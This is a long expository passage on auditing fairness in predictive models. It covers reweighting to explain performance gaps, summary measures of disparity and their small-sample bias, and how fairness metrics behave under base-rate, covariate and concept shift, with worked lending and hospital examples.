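Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check whether a difference in distribution explains a performance gap between one group and the whole population. The auditor chooses a control variable, V, which may be the features, the outcome or the score. The auditor reweights the whole population so that V has the same distribution as in the group, and compares performance on the reweighted population with performance on the group. If the two match, the difference in V explains the gap.

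The town and villages from the previous section differ only by covariate shift, which makes them a convenient test. The town has 80 safe applicants (a 90% chance of repaying) and 20 borderline ones (60%), while the villages have 20 safe and 80 borderline. Matching the villages' mix means giving each safe applicant a weight of 0.2 (20 of the 100 safe applicants are villagers) and each borderline applicant a weight of 0.8. The table gives the average squared error for three scores.

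| Score | Town | Villages | Everyone, reweighted to the villages' mix | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for everyone | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Correct in town, swapped between safe and borderline villagers | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 for everyone | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

The first row shows a population difference. The villages have more borderline applicants, who are harder to predict even with the best possible score. The second row shows a real failing, which the method detects but understates because the reweighted population includes the villagers with the wrong scores. Reweighting only the town would give 0.21 and leave 0.09 unexplained. Pfohl and colleagues prefer to reweight the whole population because the weights then always lie between 0 and 1, whereas making one group resemble another can put enormous weight on a few unusual people.

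The third row shows the main limitation, which the paper acknowledges. The score is too optimistic about borderline applicants, and this hurts accuracy most in the villages, where such applicants are common. But the score makes the same mistake about every borderline applicant, so matching on features attributes the whole accuracy gap to the population. Matching on the score would expose the problem, because everyone scores 0.9 while 84% of townspeople and 66% of villagers repay. But that check amounts to a test of sufficiency, and a lender that scores everyone at their group's base rate would pass it. An auditor needs more than one control variable and separate evidence that the model fits well.

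Pfohl and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data, training on 50,000 people in each setting and evaluating on another 20,000. The results generally agreed with the theory. Giving the model access to group membership improved log loss and calibration in every setting except under covariate shift or where the features already revealed people's groups. It didn't improve both TPR and FPR, since the two often rose or fell together.

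They then used census records from California, for which nobody knows the true causal graph, with race and ethnicity as the groups. One task was to predict whether a worker earned more than $50,000, which was true of 50% of white and 20% of Hispanic workers. Features explained much of the difference in performance between groups, and adding group membership helped only a little. The other task was to predict whether a person on a low income had public health insurance. Features generally didn't explain the differences in that task, and group membership improved predictions for nearly every group. Reweighting thus suggested something close to covariate shift in the first task but not in the second.

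An explained gap isn't necessarily acceptable, because the features used for matching may themselves reflect unfair treatment. The same problem arises under conditional statistical parity.

### Selection bias

Everything so far assumes that the data represent the population the model will serve. Pfohl and colleagues also consider what happens when some people are more likely than others to be included in the data. If selection depends only on features, group membership, or both, the best group-aware score remains calibrated in the full population. If it depends only on the outcome, the score is miscalibrated to the same extent in every group, so it still satisfies sufficiency. If it depends on the outcome together with features or group membership, sufficiency is not guaranteed either.

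The selection rates in the simulations show the size of the effect. In one simulation, 80% of people with a positive outcome and 40% of those with a negative outcome enter the data. Someone whose true chance of a positive outcome is 50% would then get a score of 67%, whichever group they belong to. In another, 80% of each group's people with a negative outcome enter the data, but only 50% of those with a positive outcome enter from the first group and 25% from the second. Someone whose true chance is 50% would then get a score of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second.

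An auditor who tested the second model on similarly selected data would find it calibrated in both groups, and matching people on the score would not reveal the problem. Lenders face this risk whenever past loan officers relied on impressions that aren't in the records. Borrowers with known outcomes may then be more likely to repay than refused applicants with identical records, and the size of this difference may vary by group. To detect the problem, an auditor needs outcomes for some of the people left out of the data, or an explicit assumption about how the others were selected.

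## Difference, ratio and variance: turning group values into one number

All five families of metrics start with one value per group, such as a selection rate, a TPR or an average loss. To apply a tolerance or rank several models, an auditor has to reduce those values to a single number. With two groups, that number is usually a difference or a ratio. With forty groups, the auditor must also decide whether to use only the extreme values or the spread across all groups, and whether a group of 100 people counts as much as a group of 1,000.

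Suppose our bank has two more groups of applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 900 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.20 |

The simple average of the four rates is 0.38, but the selection rate among all 3,000 applicants is 0.43, because few applicants belong to group 4. In the next table, r is a group's rate, m is the simple average, K is the number of groups and w is a group's share of all applicants.

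| Form | Formula | Value at equality | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | highest r − lowest r | 0 | 0.30 |
| Ratio | lowest r / highest r | 1 | 0.40 |
| Largest deviation | largest distance between r and m | 0 | 0.18 |
| Mean absolute deviation | average distance between r and m | 0 | 0.12 |
| Variance | sum of (r − m)² / (K − 1) | 0 | 0.0216 |
| Standard deviation | square root of the variance | 0 | 0.147 |
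| Variance weighted by group size | sum of w × (r − 0.43)² | 0 | 0.0089 |
| Generalized entropy index | sum of [(r / m)^α − 1] / [K × α × (α − 1)] | 0 | 0.056 (α = 2) |

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found most of these forms in research papers and auditing software. Conventions vary, and their ratio divides the highest rate by the lowest, which turns the bank's 0.40 into 2.5.

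Weighting can matter as much as the choice of formula. Group 4 accounts for half of the unweighted variance but only a fifth of the weighted variance. If the bank refused everyone in group 4, the difference would rise from 0.30 to 0.50 and the ratio would fall to 0, while the weighted standard deviation would rise only from 0.094 to 0.115.

Entropy indices come from research on income inequality. Lower values of the parameter α give more weight to groups with low rates. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the Theil index, and as α approaches 0, it becomes the mean log deviation, which is infinite if any group's rate is 0. At α = 2, the index is half the variance divided by the squared average, where the variance is computed by dividing by K instead of K − 1.

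*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) applies these indices to the benefit each person gets, because the total then splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. When decisions are yes or no, inequality within groups can make up most of the total. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the total index for the bank's original two groups is 0.720 at α = 2, of which the between-group part is 0.024. The rest comes from differences within each group between people who got loans and people who didn't, so an auditor interested in groups should report the between-group part separately.

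### Why a difference and a ratio can disagree

If every group's rate halves, the difference halves too, but the ratio and the entropy indices stay the same. Selection rates of 2% and 1% have a ratio of 0.50, but the refusal rates for the same decisions, 98% and 99%, have a ratio of 0.99. The difference is one percentage point in both cases.

The difference and the ratio can also move in opposite directions over time. *Measuring health disparities* simulated random increases in the rate of a disease in two groups. When the rates started at 20% and 19%, the two measures moved in the same direction 97% of the time. When the rates started at 20% and 0.1%, they did so only half the time, because a tiny increase in the lower rate greatly changes the ratio but barely changes the difference.

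The ratios change more systematically when an outcome becomes rarer in both groups. The ratio for having the outcome tends to move away from 1, while the ratio for avoiding it tends to move towards 1. Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, illustrates this with two groups whose test scores follow bell curves about half a standard deviation apart. The table gives each ratio as the lower rate divided by the higher.

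| | High pass mark | Low pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Share who fail | 20% and 37% | 5% and 13% |
| Ratio of fail rates | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Ratio of pass rates | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Difference | 17 points | 8 points |

With the lower pass mark, only people in the far lower tail of each curve fail, and members of the lower-scoring group are heavily over-represented there. Nearly everyone passes, so both pass rates are close to 100%. Although nobody's score has changed, the ratio of pass rates now meets the four-fifths threshold, which it narrowly missed before, while the ratio of fail rates has got worse.

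Real data often show the same pattern. Between 1990 and 1998, the share of American women over 40 who had mammograms rose from 52.7% to 68.0% among white women and from 45.2% to 60.2% among Hispanic women. The ratio for having a mammogram moved closer to equality, from 0.86 to 0.89, while the ratio for not having one moved further away, from 0.86 to 0.80. The difference barely changed. The National Center for Health Statistics responded to this problem in 2005 by recommending that researchers always compare rates of the adverse outcome. Scanlan objects that this makes reports consistent but doesn't make either ratio a sound measure of what causes the gap.

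The pattern usually holds, but not always, because the gap between the underlying distributions may change as well. According to Scanlan, federal regulators encouraged lenders to refuse fewer loans and schools to suspend fewer students to shrink the racial ratios in those outcomes, although making an outcome rarer usually makes its ratio more extreme.

Scanlan prefers to estimate how many standard deviations separate the two groups' distributions. In American income data from 2004, this estimate stays near 0.54 whether one counts people below 125%, 100% or 75% of the poverty line, while the ratio of black to white rates rises from 2.08 to 2.48. But the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distributions and means little to a refused applicant. Scanlan seems right that a change in a ratio is poor evidence that the causes of a gap have changed. The ratio of refusal rates is still the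 right measure of how much more often one group is refused.

### A hospital audit with two verdicts

*Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) gives a case where the difference and the ratio lead to opposite conclusions. One of its models, a logistic regression, predicts which hospital stays by diabetes patients will lead to readmission within 30 days. It flags roughly the riskiest 10%, as a hospital might to offer extra support. Another predicts mortgage approvals in California and approves about 90%. The table compares selection rates by race, with 95% intervals in brackets.

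| | Readmission model | Mortgage model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.0463 (0.0229 to 0.1012) | 0.0935 (0.0771 to 0.1354) |
| Ratio | 0.580 (0.193 to 0.796) | 0.900 (0.859 to 0.917) |
| Tolerance of 0.05 on the difference | pass | fail |
| Four-fifths rule | fail | pass |

Scanlan's pattern helps explain the reversal. A gap of under five points produces a low ratio for flags because they are rare. Mortgage approvals are common, so a gap twice as large leaves their ratio at 0.90. The ratio for mortgage refusals, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.40.

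The readmission result also depends on very few people. The figures imply that the model flagged 9 of 141 stays by Asian patients (6.4%), compared with 11.0% of 14,761 stays by Caucasian patients. Four more flags among the 141 would have raised the Asian rate to 84% of the Caucasian rate. Although the ratio is far below 0.80, a standard significance test of the gap gives a p-value of 0.08, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

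Zhang and Chu mainly wanted to find out whether an audit gives the same verdict when the same model runs on different hardware or with different numerical precision. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and chips and software differ in how they round. Zhang and Chu kept the trained models, records, cut-offs and audit code the same and varied the arithmetic. They tested three types of conventional model and two language models on income, employment, mortgage and readmission data.

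Changing only the arithmetic affected few people. The smaller language model made 204,204 decisions, and one common faster setting changed 41 of them on one chip and 39 on another. No such change reversed a verdict under the tests Zhang and Chu chose in advance. When they weighted the census records to represent California's population, one gap did cross the tolerance, but only from 0.04999 to just over 0.05.

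Lower-precision configurations, which companies use to run models more cheaply, had larger effects. They sometimes changed the stored weights or the software as well as the arithmetic. One raised the share of people the larger language model selected in the employment task from 45% to 54%. The gap between men and women fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417, which turned a fail into a pass. When Zhang and Chu made both configurations select the same number of people, the gap under lower precision was 0.0541, so the pass depended on selecting more people. No configuration changed a result under the four-fifths rule.

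Lower precision also reversed the readmission model's verdict. Storing its weights in 8 bits changed only 26 of 19,938 decisions but moved the racial gap from 0.0463 to 0.0540. One fewer flag among the 141 Asian patients' stays would have been enough to push the gap past the 0.05 tolerance. Sampling error was already much larger than this change, with an original interval of 0.0229 to 0.1012. At the cut-offs fixed in advance, whenever a configuration reversed a pass-or-fail verdict, the tolerance lay inside the sampling interval. An auditor should therefore record the configuration, but will usually learn more from checking whether the sample is large enough to support a verdict.

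### Why small samples inflate gaps

Suppose a bank's true approval rate is 50% for each of two groups, and an auditor samples 100 applicants from each. Each sample rate has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of 5 × √2, or about 7.1 points. If the auditor always subtracts group 2's rate from group 1's, the positive and negative errors cancel on average. If the auditor reports the absolute difference instead, the errors no longer cancel, and the average reported gap is √(2/π) × 7.1, or about 5.6 points, although the true gap is zero.

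This bank's gap would exceed a five-point tolerance in about 44% of such samples. With 10,000 people per group, the average gap would be 0.56 points.

Adding groups makes the problem worse, because the highest and lowest rates are more likely to be extreme by chance. If the total sample is fixed, each group also gets smaller. The next table shows roughly what an auditor would find on average with 5,000 people when every group's true rate is 50%.

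| Groups | People in each | Highest minus lowest rate | Variance across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 4 points | 0.00025 |
| 10 | 500 | 7 points | 0.0005 |
| 50 | 100 | 22 points | 0.0025 |

Lum and colleagues simulated this for 5 to 150 groups, with and without real differences between them. The difference, the ratio, both kinds of deviation, the variance and the entropy index all exaggerated the disparity on average, and each exaggerated it more as the number of groups rose. An auditor who compares 15 age bands with 40 languages could conclude that a model is less fair across languages even when the true spread is the same. Uneven group sizes also matter, since a few groups of very different sizes can produce a larger error than many equal ones.

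Sampling error can make a metric seem to get worse when an auditor moves from one population to another. If a lender measures the gap between groups on a million past applicants and then on 500 applicants in a new region, the second gap will tend to be larger even if the lender treats both populations identically.

### Correcting the variance

Lum and colleagues included the variance in their list, although they hadn't found anyone using it to summarise such disparities, because its error has a simple formula:

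expected variance of observed rates = variance of true rates + average squared standard error

An auditor can estimate the last term from the data and subtract it. For a rate r based on n people, the squared standard error is approximately r × (1 − r) / n. For a TPR, n is the number of people in the group with the positive outcome, which may be much smaller than the group's total size.

For the bank's four groups, the average squared standard error is 0.0006, so the correction reduces the variance from 0.0216 to 0.0210. If each group had a tenth as many applicants but the same rate, the correction would be 0.0059 and the variance would fall to 0.0157. Group 4 accounts for about two thirds of the correction in both cases, because its rate is the least certain.

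Statisticians have used this correction since William Cochran introduced it in 1954. Sampling error can make the result negative, and statisticians usually report zero instead, but the estimate is right on average only if negative results are kept. The correction also works badly for tiny groups. If a bank approves all five members of a group, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though five people are too few to establish the rate exactly.

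The auditor also needs an interval around the estimate. A common method, the bootstrap, draws many new samples at random from the existing data, allowing repeats, and records how much the result varies. But this adds a second round of sampling error to the one already in the data, so subtracting the error once is no longer enough. Lum and colleagues derive a "double-corrected" estimate that subtracts, for each group in each new sample:

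2 × r × (1 − r) / n − r × (1 − r) / n²

One simulation used 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true rate of 0.80, so the true variance between groups was zero. A 95% interval should contain the true variance about 95% of the time. The uncorrected and single-corrected intervals never contained it, and the double-corrected intervals contained it 99.7% of the time. When the true rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the uncorrected intervals contained the true variance 15.4% of the time, the single-corrected 67.6% and the double-corrected 94.9%.

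The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on American census records from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals implied that its TPR differed across racial groups and age groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero in both cases. The TPRs may still have differed. The oldest age band contained only 0.1% of the test records, or about 15 people, so even a large gap there could have gone undetected.

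The difference between the highest and lowest rates has no equally simple correction. An auditor can avoid part of the problem by naming the two groups before looking at the data and keeping the sign of the difference. *Summary Measures of Health Inequality* describes several ways to choose the comparison, such as the richest group with the poorest, or every group with a fixed reference group. But the audit may then miss a large gap affecting some other group. Leaving out small groups also reduces the error, but it excludes people who may already be at a disadvantage.

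### What to report beside the number

A ratio of 0.50 could come from selection rates of 80% and 40% or of 2% and 1%, so an auditor should report the rates themselves. A difference of 0.05 could also come from many pairs of rates. *Measuring health inequalities in the context of sustainable development goals* recommends calculating both absolute and relative measures, and for yes-or-no decisions it makes sense to report the ratio for the negative decision too.

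An unsigned difference, a ratio or a variance also does not show which group is worse off. Some auditing tools add this information, such as the one described in TorchMetrics' *Group Fairness*, which labels each ratio with the groups that have the lowest and highest rates. The group with the lowest rate is worse off only if the positive decision is a benefit.

For equalized odds, the auditor should say which error rate produced the result. Fairlearn calculates the gaps in TPR and FPR and returns only the larger one. In a toy example in its guide, with 18 people in three groups, the result is 1.0, the largest possible value, although the TPR gap is only 0.20. The 1.0 comes from FPRs of 1 and 0, which are based on two people in one group and one person in another.

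That example shows why a report should include the count behind each rate, an interval, the number of groups compared and any weighting by group size. For the readmission model, a useful summary would be that it flagged 6.4% of 141 stays by Asian patients and 11.0% of 14,761 stays by Caucasian patients, the lowest and highest rates among five racial groups. A reader could then see that the low ratio is a reason to collect more data on Asian patients before deciding whether the model treats them differently.

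## Which metrics survive which change in the population

Our bank may want to know whether its impact ratio of 0.64 will hold next year or in another region. That depends on how the new applicants differ from the old ones. Throughout this section, the bank computes its score in the same way and uses the same cut-off, and only the population changes.

| Change | What changes | What stays the same within each group | Example |
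|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate shift within groups | the base rate | the features of people with a given outcome | a disease spreads in one group, with the same symptoms |
| Covariate shift | the mix of features | the chance of the outcome given the features | a bank advertises to people with lower incomes |
| Concept shift | the chance of the outcome given the features | the mix of features | interest rates rise, and people with the same records default more often |
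| Change in group sizes | each group's share of the population | everything | more women apply |

The results below require base-rate shift and covariate shift to be defined within each group, as they are in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022). Asiaee and Aryan point out that the classical definition of a base-rate shift ignores groups and requires only that people with the same outcome look the same as before. If group 1's base rate falls from 50% to 10%, group 1 supplies 100 of the bank's 300 repayers instead of 500 of 700. Repayers as a whole may then look different, even though each group's repayers look the same as before.

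Suppose that the bank's score takes only three values in group 1 and is calibrated there, and that the cut-off is 0.5. The "Original" column below repeats group 1's four cells, and the other columns show three separate invented changes to that group. Group 2 keeps its selection rate of 0.32, TPR of 0.80, FPR of 0.20 and PPV of 0.50.

| Group 1 | Original | Base-rate shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
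|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants scoring 0.9 (share who would repay) | 250 (90%) | 90 (50%) | 50 (90%) | 250 (90%) |
| Applicants scoring 0.7 | 250 (70%) | 170 (21%) | 150 (70%) | 250 (50%) |
| Applicants scoring 0.2 | 500 (20%) | 740 (3%) | 800 (20%) | 500 (20%) |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
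| PPV | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| AUC within the group | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Average squared error | 0.155 | 0.148 | 0.164 | 0.175 |
| Impact ratio with group 2 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

### Base-rate shift within groups

Group 1's base rate falls from 50% to 10%, which leaves 100 repayers and 900 defaulters. Under base-rate shift, those 100 repayers have the same mix of features as the original 500. The score depends only on a person's features and group, so its distribution among repayers is also the same, and the bank still approves 80% of them. For the same reason, the FPR stays at 0.20.

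Asiaee and Aryan prove that a system that satisfies equalized odds or equality of opportunity in the source population also satisfies it in the target population, however the groups' base rates change. The argument holds at every cut-off, so each group's ROC curve and AUC, the cross-group AUC, and balance for the positive and negative classes also stay fixed. The AUC for the whole population can change, because it depends on how many repayers and defaulters each group contributes.

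Selection rates, however, change with the base rate. The bank now approves 80 repayers and 180 defaulters in group 1, so the selection rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. Group 2's rate is still 0.32. The impact ratio, which failed the four-fifths rule at 0.64, is now 0.26 / 0.32 = 0.81, which passes, and group 2 has become the favoured group. An auditor might see this as progress by the bank, although the bank has done nothing. The bank passes only while group 1's base rate is between about 9% and 33%. At 5% the ratio would be 0.72, and the bank would fail again because it approved too few people in group 1.

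Rearranging the formula shows how fast selection rates move:

selection rate = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

Each percentage point of change in the base rate moves the selection rate by TPR − FPR points, which is 0.6 for our bank. This difference is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for one that selects people at random. Chen and colleagues use it to bound how far the gap in selection rates can move, and describe the result as a trade-off between accuracy and how well fairness carries over. The better a system predicts, the less we can infer about the gap in selection rates in one population from the gap in another.

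If a system satisfies statistical parity in the source population, it will still do so in the target population only if the two groups' selection rates move by the same amount:

(change in p₁) × (TPR₁ − FPR₁) = (change in p₂) × (TPR₂ − FPR₂)

Asiaee and Aryan prove this condition and conclude that a useful system will normally lose parity when base rates change, so they offer an algorithm for resetting the cut-offs. In a remark, they also claim that parity survives under a looser condition, that all base rates change in the same proportion, but this is not true in general. Suppose the bank had used separate cut-offs to reach parity at a selection rate of 0.40, with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.10 in group 1, and a TPR of 0.88 and an FPR of 0.28 in group 2.

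| Change in base rates | Selection rate in group 1 | Selection rate in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (50% and 20%) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both halve (25% and 10%) | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Both fall by 10 points (40% and 10%) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Only group 1's falls (10% and 20%) | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Equal percentage-point falls preserve parity here because TPR − FPR is 0.6 in both groups. In the last row, the impact ratio is 0.40, so the bank that had equalized its selection rates now does far worse on the four-fifths rule than the bank that ignored them.

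PPV is easiest to follow as odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [p / (1 − p)] × (TPR / FPR)

Group 1 has a TPR/FPR ratio of 4. Its base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the odds that an approved applicant will repay fall from 4 to 4/9, and the PPV falls from 0.80 to 0.31. Group 1 used to have the higher PPV and now has the lower one.

Only the base-rate odds change, so predictive parity survives only if they change by the same factor in every group. Asiaee and Aryan call this condition a nonlinear constraint. For example, halving the odds in both of the bank's groups would lower the base rates from 50% to 33% in one and from 20% to 11% in the other. False omission rates follow the same rule, with (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR) in place of TPR / FPR.

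Changes of the same size in the base rate can also affect PPV by very different amounts. With the bank's error rates, a fall in the base rate from 50% to 40% lowers PPV from 0.80 to 0.73, while a fall from 20% to 10% lowers it from 0.50 to 0.31.

The shift also breaks calibration. In group 1, people who score 0.9 used to repay 90% of the time and now repay 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds of repayment at every score change by the same factor as the base-rate odds, here 1/9, so at a score of 0.9 they fall from 9:1 to 1:1. A score of 0.9 no longer corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups. If the odds had fallen by the same factor in every group, the scores would be too high for everyone, but they would still satisfy sufficiency if they had done so before.

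Accuracy and average loss are weighted averages over repayers and defaulters, with weights p and 1 − p, so they generally change when p does. The bank's accuracy stays at 0.80 only because its TPR happens to equal 1 − FPR. With an FPR of 0.10 in both groups, group 1's accuracy would rise from 0.85 to 0.89 and overtake group 2's 0.88. The F1-score falls from 0.80 to 0.44. The average squared error improves slightly, from 0.155 to 0.148, because the score's errors are smaller on average for defaulters, who are now more numerous, so a loss-based metric can improve even as the score becomes seriously misleading.

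### When base-rate shift is plausible

The guarantee for equalized odds depends on its assumption, which is most plausible when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and the disease becomes more common without changing how it presents. Asiaee and Aryan also suggest credit risk and reoffending as examples. Lending seems a weaker case, because income and credit history come before repayment. To keep the same distribution of scores among repayers in the table, the share of group 1 scoring 0.9 had to fall from 25% to 9% while those applicants' repayment rate fell from 90% to 50%. A wave of job losses might cause similar changes, but it would be a coincidence if they kept that distribution exactly the same.

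Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, suggest that a base-rate shift could come from a new contraceptive pill, which would affect only women, or from updated diagnostic criteria that fit one group better. The diagnostic criteria are a doubtful example because they would add patients whom doctors had previously missed. Doctors may have missed them because their symptoms were unusual, and a model might miss them too.

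When researchers create the shift themselves, the assumption holds exactly. In Asiaee and Aryan's synthetic data, the gap in equalized odds stayed near 0.03 while the gap in selection rates ranged from almost zero to over 0.2. This confirms the algebra but isn't evidence that real populations change this way.

Medical researchers have long known that the assumption can fail through the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that many diseases are defined by a threshold on a continuous trait, as diabetes is by blood glucose. Tests are most likely to misclassify people near the threshold. If everyone's glucose falls a little, fewer people have diabetes, and those who still have it are closer to the threshold, so the test misses a larger share of them. In one set of simulations, the TPR and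 the true negative rate each varied by 30% as the base rate changed.

A test's error rates can also differ between populations with the same base rate. When 20% of people had the disease, the simulated test had a TPR of 0.85 and a true negative rate of 0.95 if the trait followed a single bell curve. If the trait had two widely separated peaks, the rates were 0.98 and 0.99, because fewer people were near the threshold. Similarly, a pregnancy test will look better at an antenatal clinic, where most pregnancies are well established, than in the wider community, where some have barely begun.

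Ability to repay is probably a continuous trait as well. In a recession that lowers everyone's income, people who can still repay have less to spare, so a smaller share of them will score above the cut-off. If the recession hits only one group, groups that previously had equal TPRs will no longer have them.

Evidence from medicine suggests that this is a practical problem. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests and found that a higher base rate tended to go with a higher TPR and a lower true negative rate, as the spectrum effect predicts. An earlier analysis of 416 studies, *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found a significant association in 8 of 23 meta-analyses. According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, the true negative rate in that analysis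 fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each one-point rise in the base rate. Studies with different base rates may also differ in their patients and methods, so the base rate itself may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, places with different base rates often have different TPRs, which is a problem for an auditor who wants to reuse a TPR from one place in another.

### Covariate shift

Suppose instead that an advertising campaign brings in applicants with weaker records, but people with any given record are as likely to repay as before. In the "Covariate shift" column, the number of people in group 1 who score 0.9 falls from 250 to 50, and the number who score 0.2 rises from 500 to 800.

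The selection rate falls to 0.20. The TPR falls from 0.80 to 0.48, even though the bank treats each kind of applicant as it did before, because the repayers are now a different mix of people. Of the 310 who would repay, 160 score 0.2 and don't get a loan, compared with 100 of the original 500. Defaulters are also more likely than before to have low scores, so the FPR falls to 0.07. The bank used to satisfy equalized odds and now has a TPR gap of 32 points between the groups. Its accuracy in group 1 has fallen by only one point, so an auditor who monitored accuracy would probably miss this gap.

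The PPV falls less, from 0.80 to 0.75, because it depends only on the mix of people above the cut-off, as it did with the town and the villages.

Mistaking covariate shift for base-rate shift leads to bad predictions. An auditor who knew only that group 1's base rate had fallen to 31% might apply the formulas from the previous case and expect a selection rate of 0.39, a TPR of 0.80 and a PPV of 0.64. The true figures are 0.20, 0.48 and 0.75. For the same reason, engineers who equalize TPRs in their own data cannot rely on them staying equal after a covariate shift. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2020) criticises methods that equalize TPRs this way for depending only on measurements from the source population.

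Conditional statistical parity can survive a population change that ordinary statistical parity doesn't. In the earlier breakdown by income, the bank approved 60% of higher-income and 20% of lower-income applicants in both groups. If group 1's income mix changes to match group 2's and nothing else changes, group 1's overall selection rate falls from 0.50 to 0.32, but its rate at each income level stays the same. The rates at each income level carry over only if the other features of people at that level also stay the same.

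Calibration survives every covariate shift only if the score equals the true probability of the outcome given a person's features and group. The three-value score meets this condition if people with the same score all have the same chance of repaying. But suppose the bank used a coarser score that gave 0.8 to everyone who now gets 0.9 or 0.7. It would be calibrated in the original population, where 400 of those 500 people repay. After the shift, only 150 of 200 (75%) repay, because the mix of the two groups has changed. Recalibrating the coarse score on the original data would not help, because it was already calibrated there. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) uses a synthetic example to show that calibrating on source data can give a different result from calibrating on target data.

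Multicalibration is a weaker property that protects against a limited range of shifts. It requires a score to be calibrated within many overlapping subgroups, such as young applicants with short credit histories, as well as within each group. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that a multicalibrated score stays calibrated under covariate shift if the collection of subgroups is rich enough, and proves that such a score comes close to the best possible prediction. For the collection to be rich enough, *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) requires that the functions defining the subgroups can approximate how much more or less common each kind of person becomes in the new population. The coarse score fails because it was never calibrated separately among the applicants who now get 0.9 and those who now get 0.7.

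Covariate shift is most plausible when the features come before the outcome and include everything relevant that differs between the populations. A lender that knows only income and credit history should be cautious about assuming it. If new applicants have less secure jobs than earlier applicants with identical records, they will default more often, and the change is not purely a covariate shift.

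### Concept shift and systems that change outcomes

In the "Concept shift" column, the applicants look the same as before, but those who score 0.7 now repay 50% of the time instead of 70%. The selection rate stays at 0.50 because it doesn't depend on outcomes. Statistical parity and the impact ratio therefore survive any concept shift. This isn't necessarily good, since the bank keeps lending to people who have become much worse risks. The TPR, FPR, PPV, accuracy, AUC and average loss all change, and a score of 0.7 is no longer calibrated.

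A system can cause this kind of change itself. For example, people may learn what a lender rewards and change their features. Chen and colleagues model the case in which someone who improves their record also becomes a better risk, and they treat the result as covariate shift. If applicants improve their records without becoming better risks, the chance of repayment for a given record falls, which is concept shift.

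A system also affects outcomes through the decisions people make with it. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) shows how this can undo a fairness criterion even if the population stays the same. In its invented example, men and women apply for loans, and the outcome is whether an applicant becomes a homeowner within a certain time. In one group, 80% have high incomes, compared with 60% in the other. The percentages in the last two rows follow from the paper's assumption that a loan multiplies the odds of becoming a homeowner by ten.

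| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers approve | 80% | 30% |
| Become homeowners without a loan | 80% | 30% |
| Become homeowners with a loan | 98% | 81% |
| Become homeowners overall | 94% | 45% |

A model that learns from these records will predict that high-income applicants become homeowners and that low-income applicants don't. Its positive predictions are right 94% of the time and its negative predictions 55% of the time. Both figures are the same for men and women, so the model satisfies sufficiency.

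Loan officers then start using the model and decide to approve more of the people in the poorer group whom it predicts will not become homeowners. If the approval rate for these people rises from 30% to 90%, then on the paper's assumptions 76% of them will become homeowners. The model's negative predictions for the group are then right only 24% of the time, against 55% in the other group. The model still makes a positive prediction for 80% of one group and 60% of the other, so the gap in selection rates is unchanged. Sufficiency has failed because the officers helped people, which suggests that a worse value of a metric after deployment is not always a bad sign.

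Mishler and Dalmasso's other model is useless because it bases its predictions on a random number. It makes a positive prediction for about 31% of people, whatever their group or outcome, so it satisfies equalized odds, with a TPR and an FPR of 0.31 in both groups. If loan officers trust the model and approve everyone in the poorer group who gets a positive prediction, the loans help make those predictions come true. That group's FPR then drops to 0.14 and its TPR rises to 0.35. Equalized odds no longer holds, and the random number appears to predict home ownership in that group.

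Equalized odds and sufficiency survive a change in loan officers' behaviour if they are defined with counterfactual outcomes, such as whether a person would become a homeowner without a loan. This works because the officers' decisions don't affect those outcomes. However, nobody observes the outcomes for people who did get a loan, so they have to be estimated. The approach also assumes that the population and its response to loans stay the same, so it doesn't protect against covariate shift.

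Our bank's outcome Y is already counterfactual, because it is whether an applicant would repay if approved. Approving more people doesn't change Y, but raising interest rates for applicants with low scores might, since higher rates make loans harder to repay.

### Changes only in group sizes

If groups grow or shrink but the mix of people within each group stays the same, each group's selection rate, TPR, PPV, accuracy and average loss don't change. Neither do the differences and ratios of these metrics between groups.

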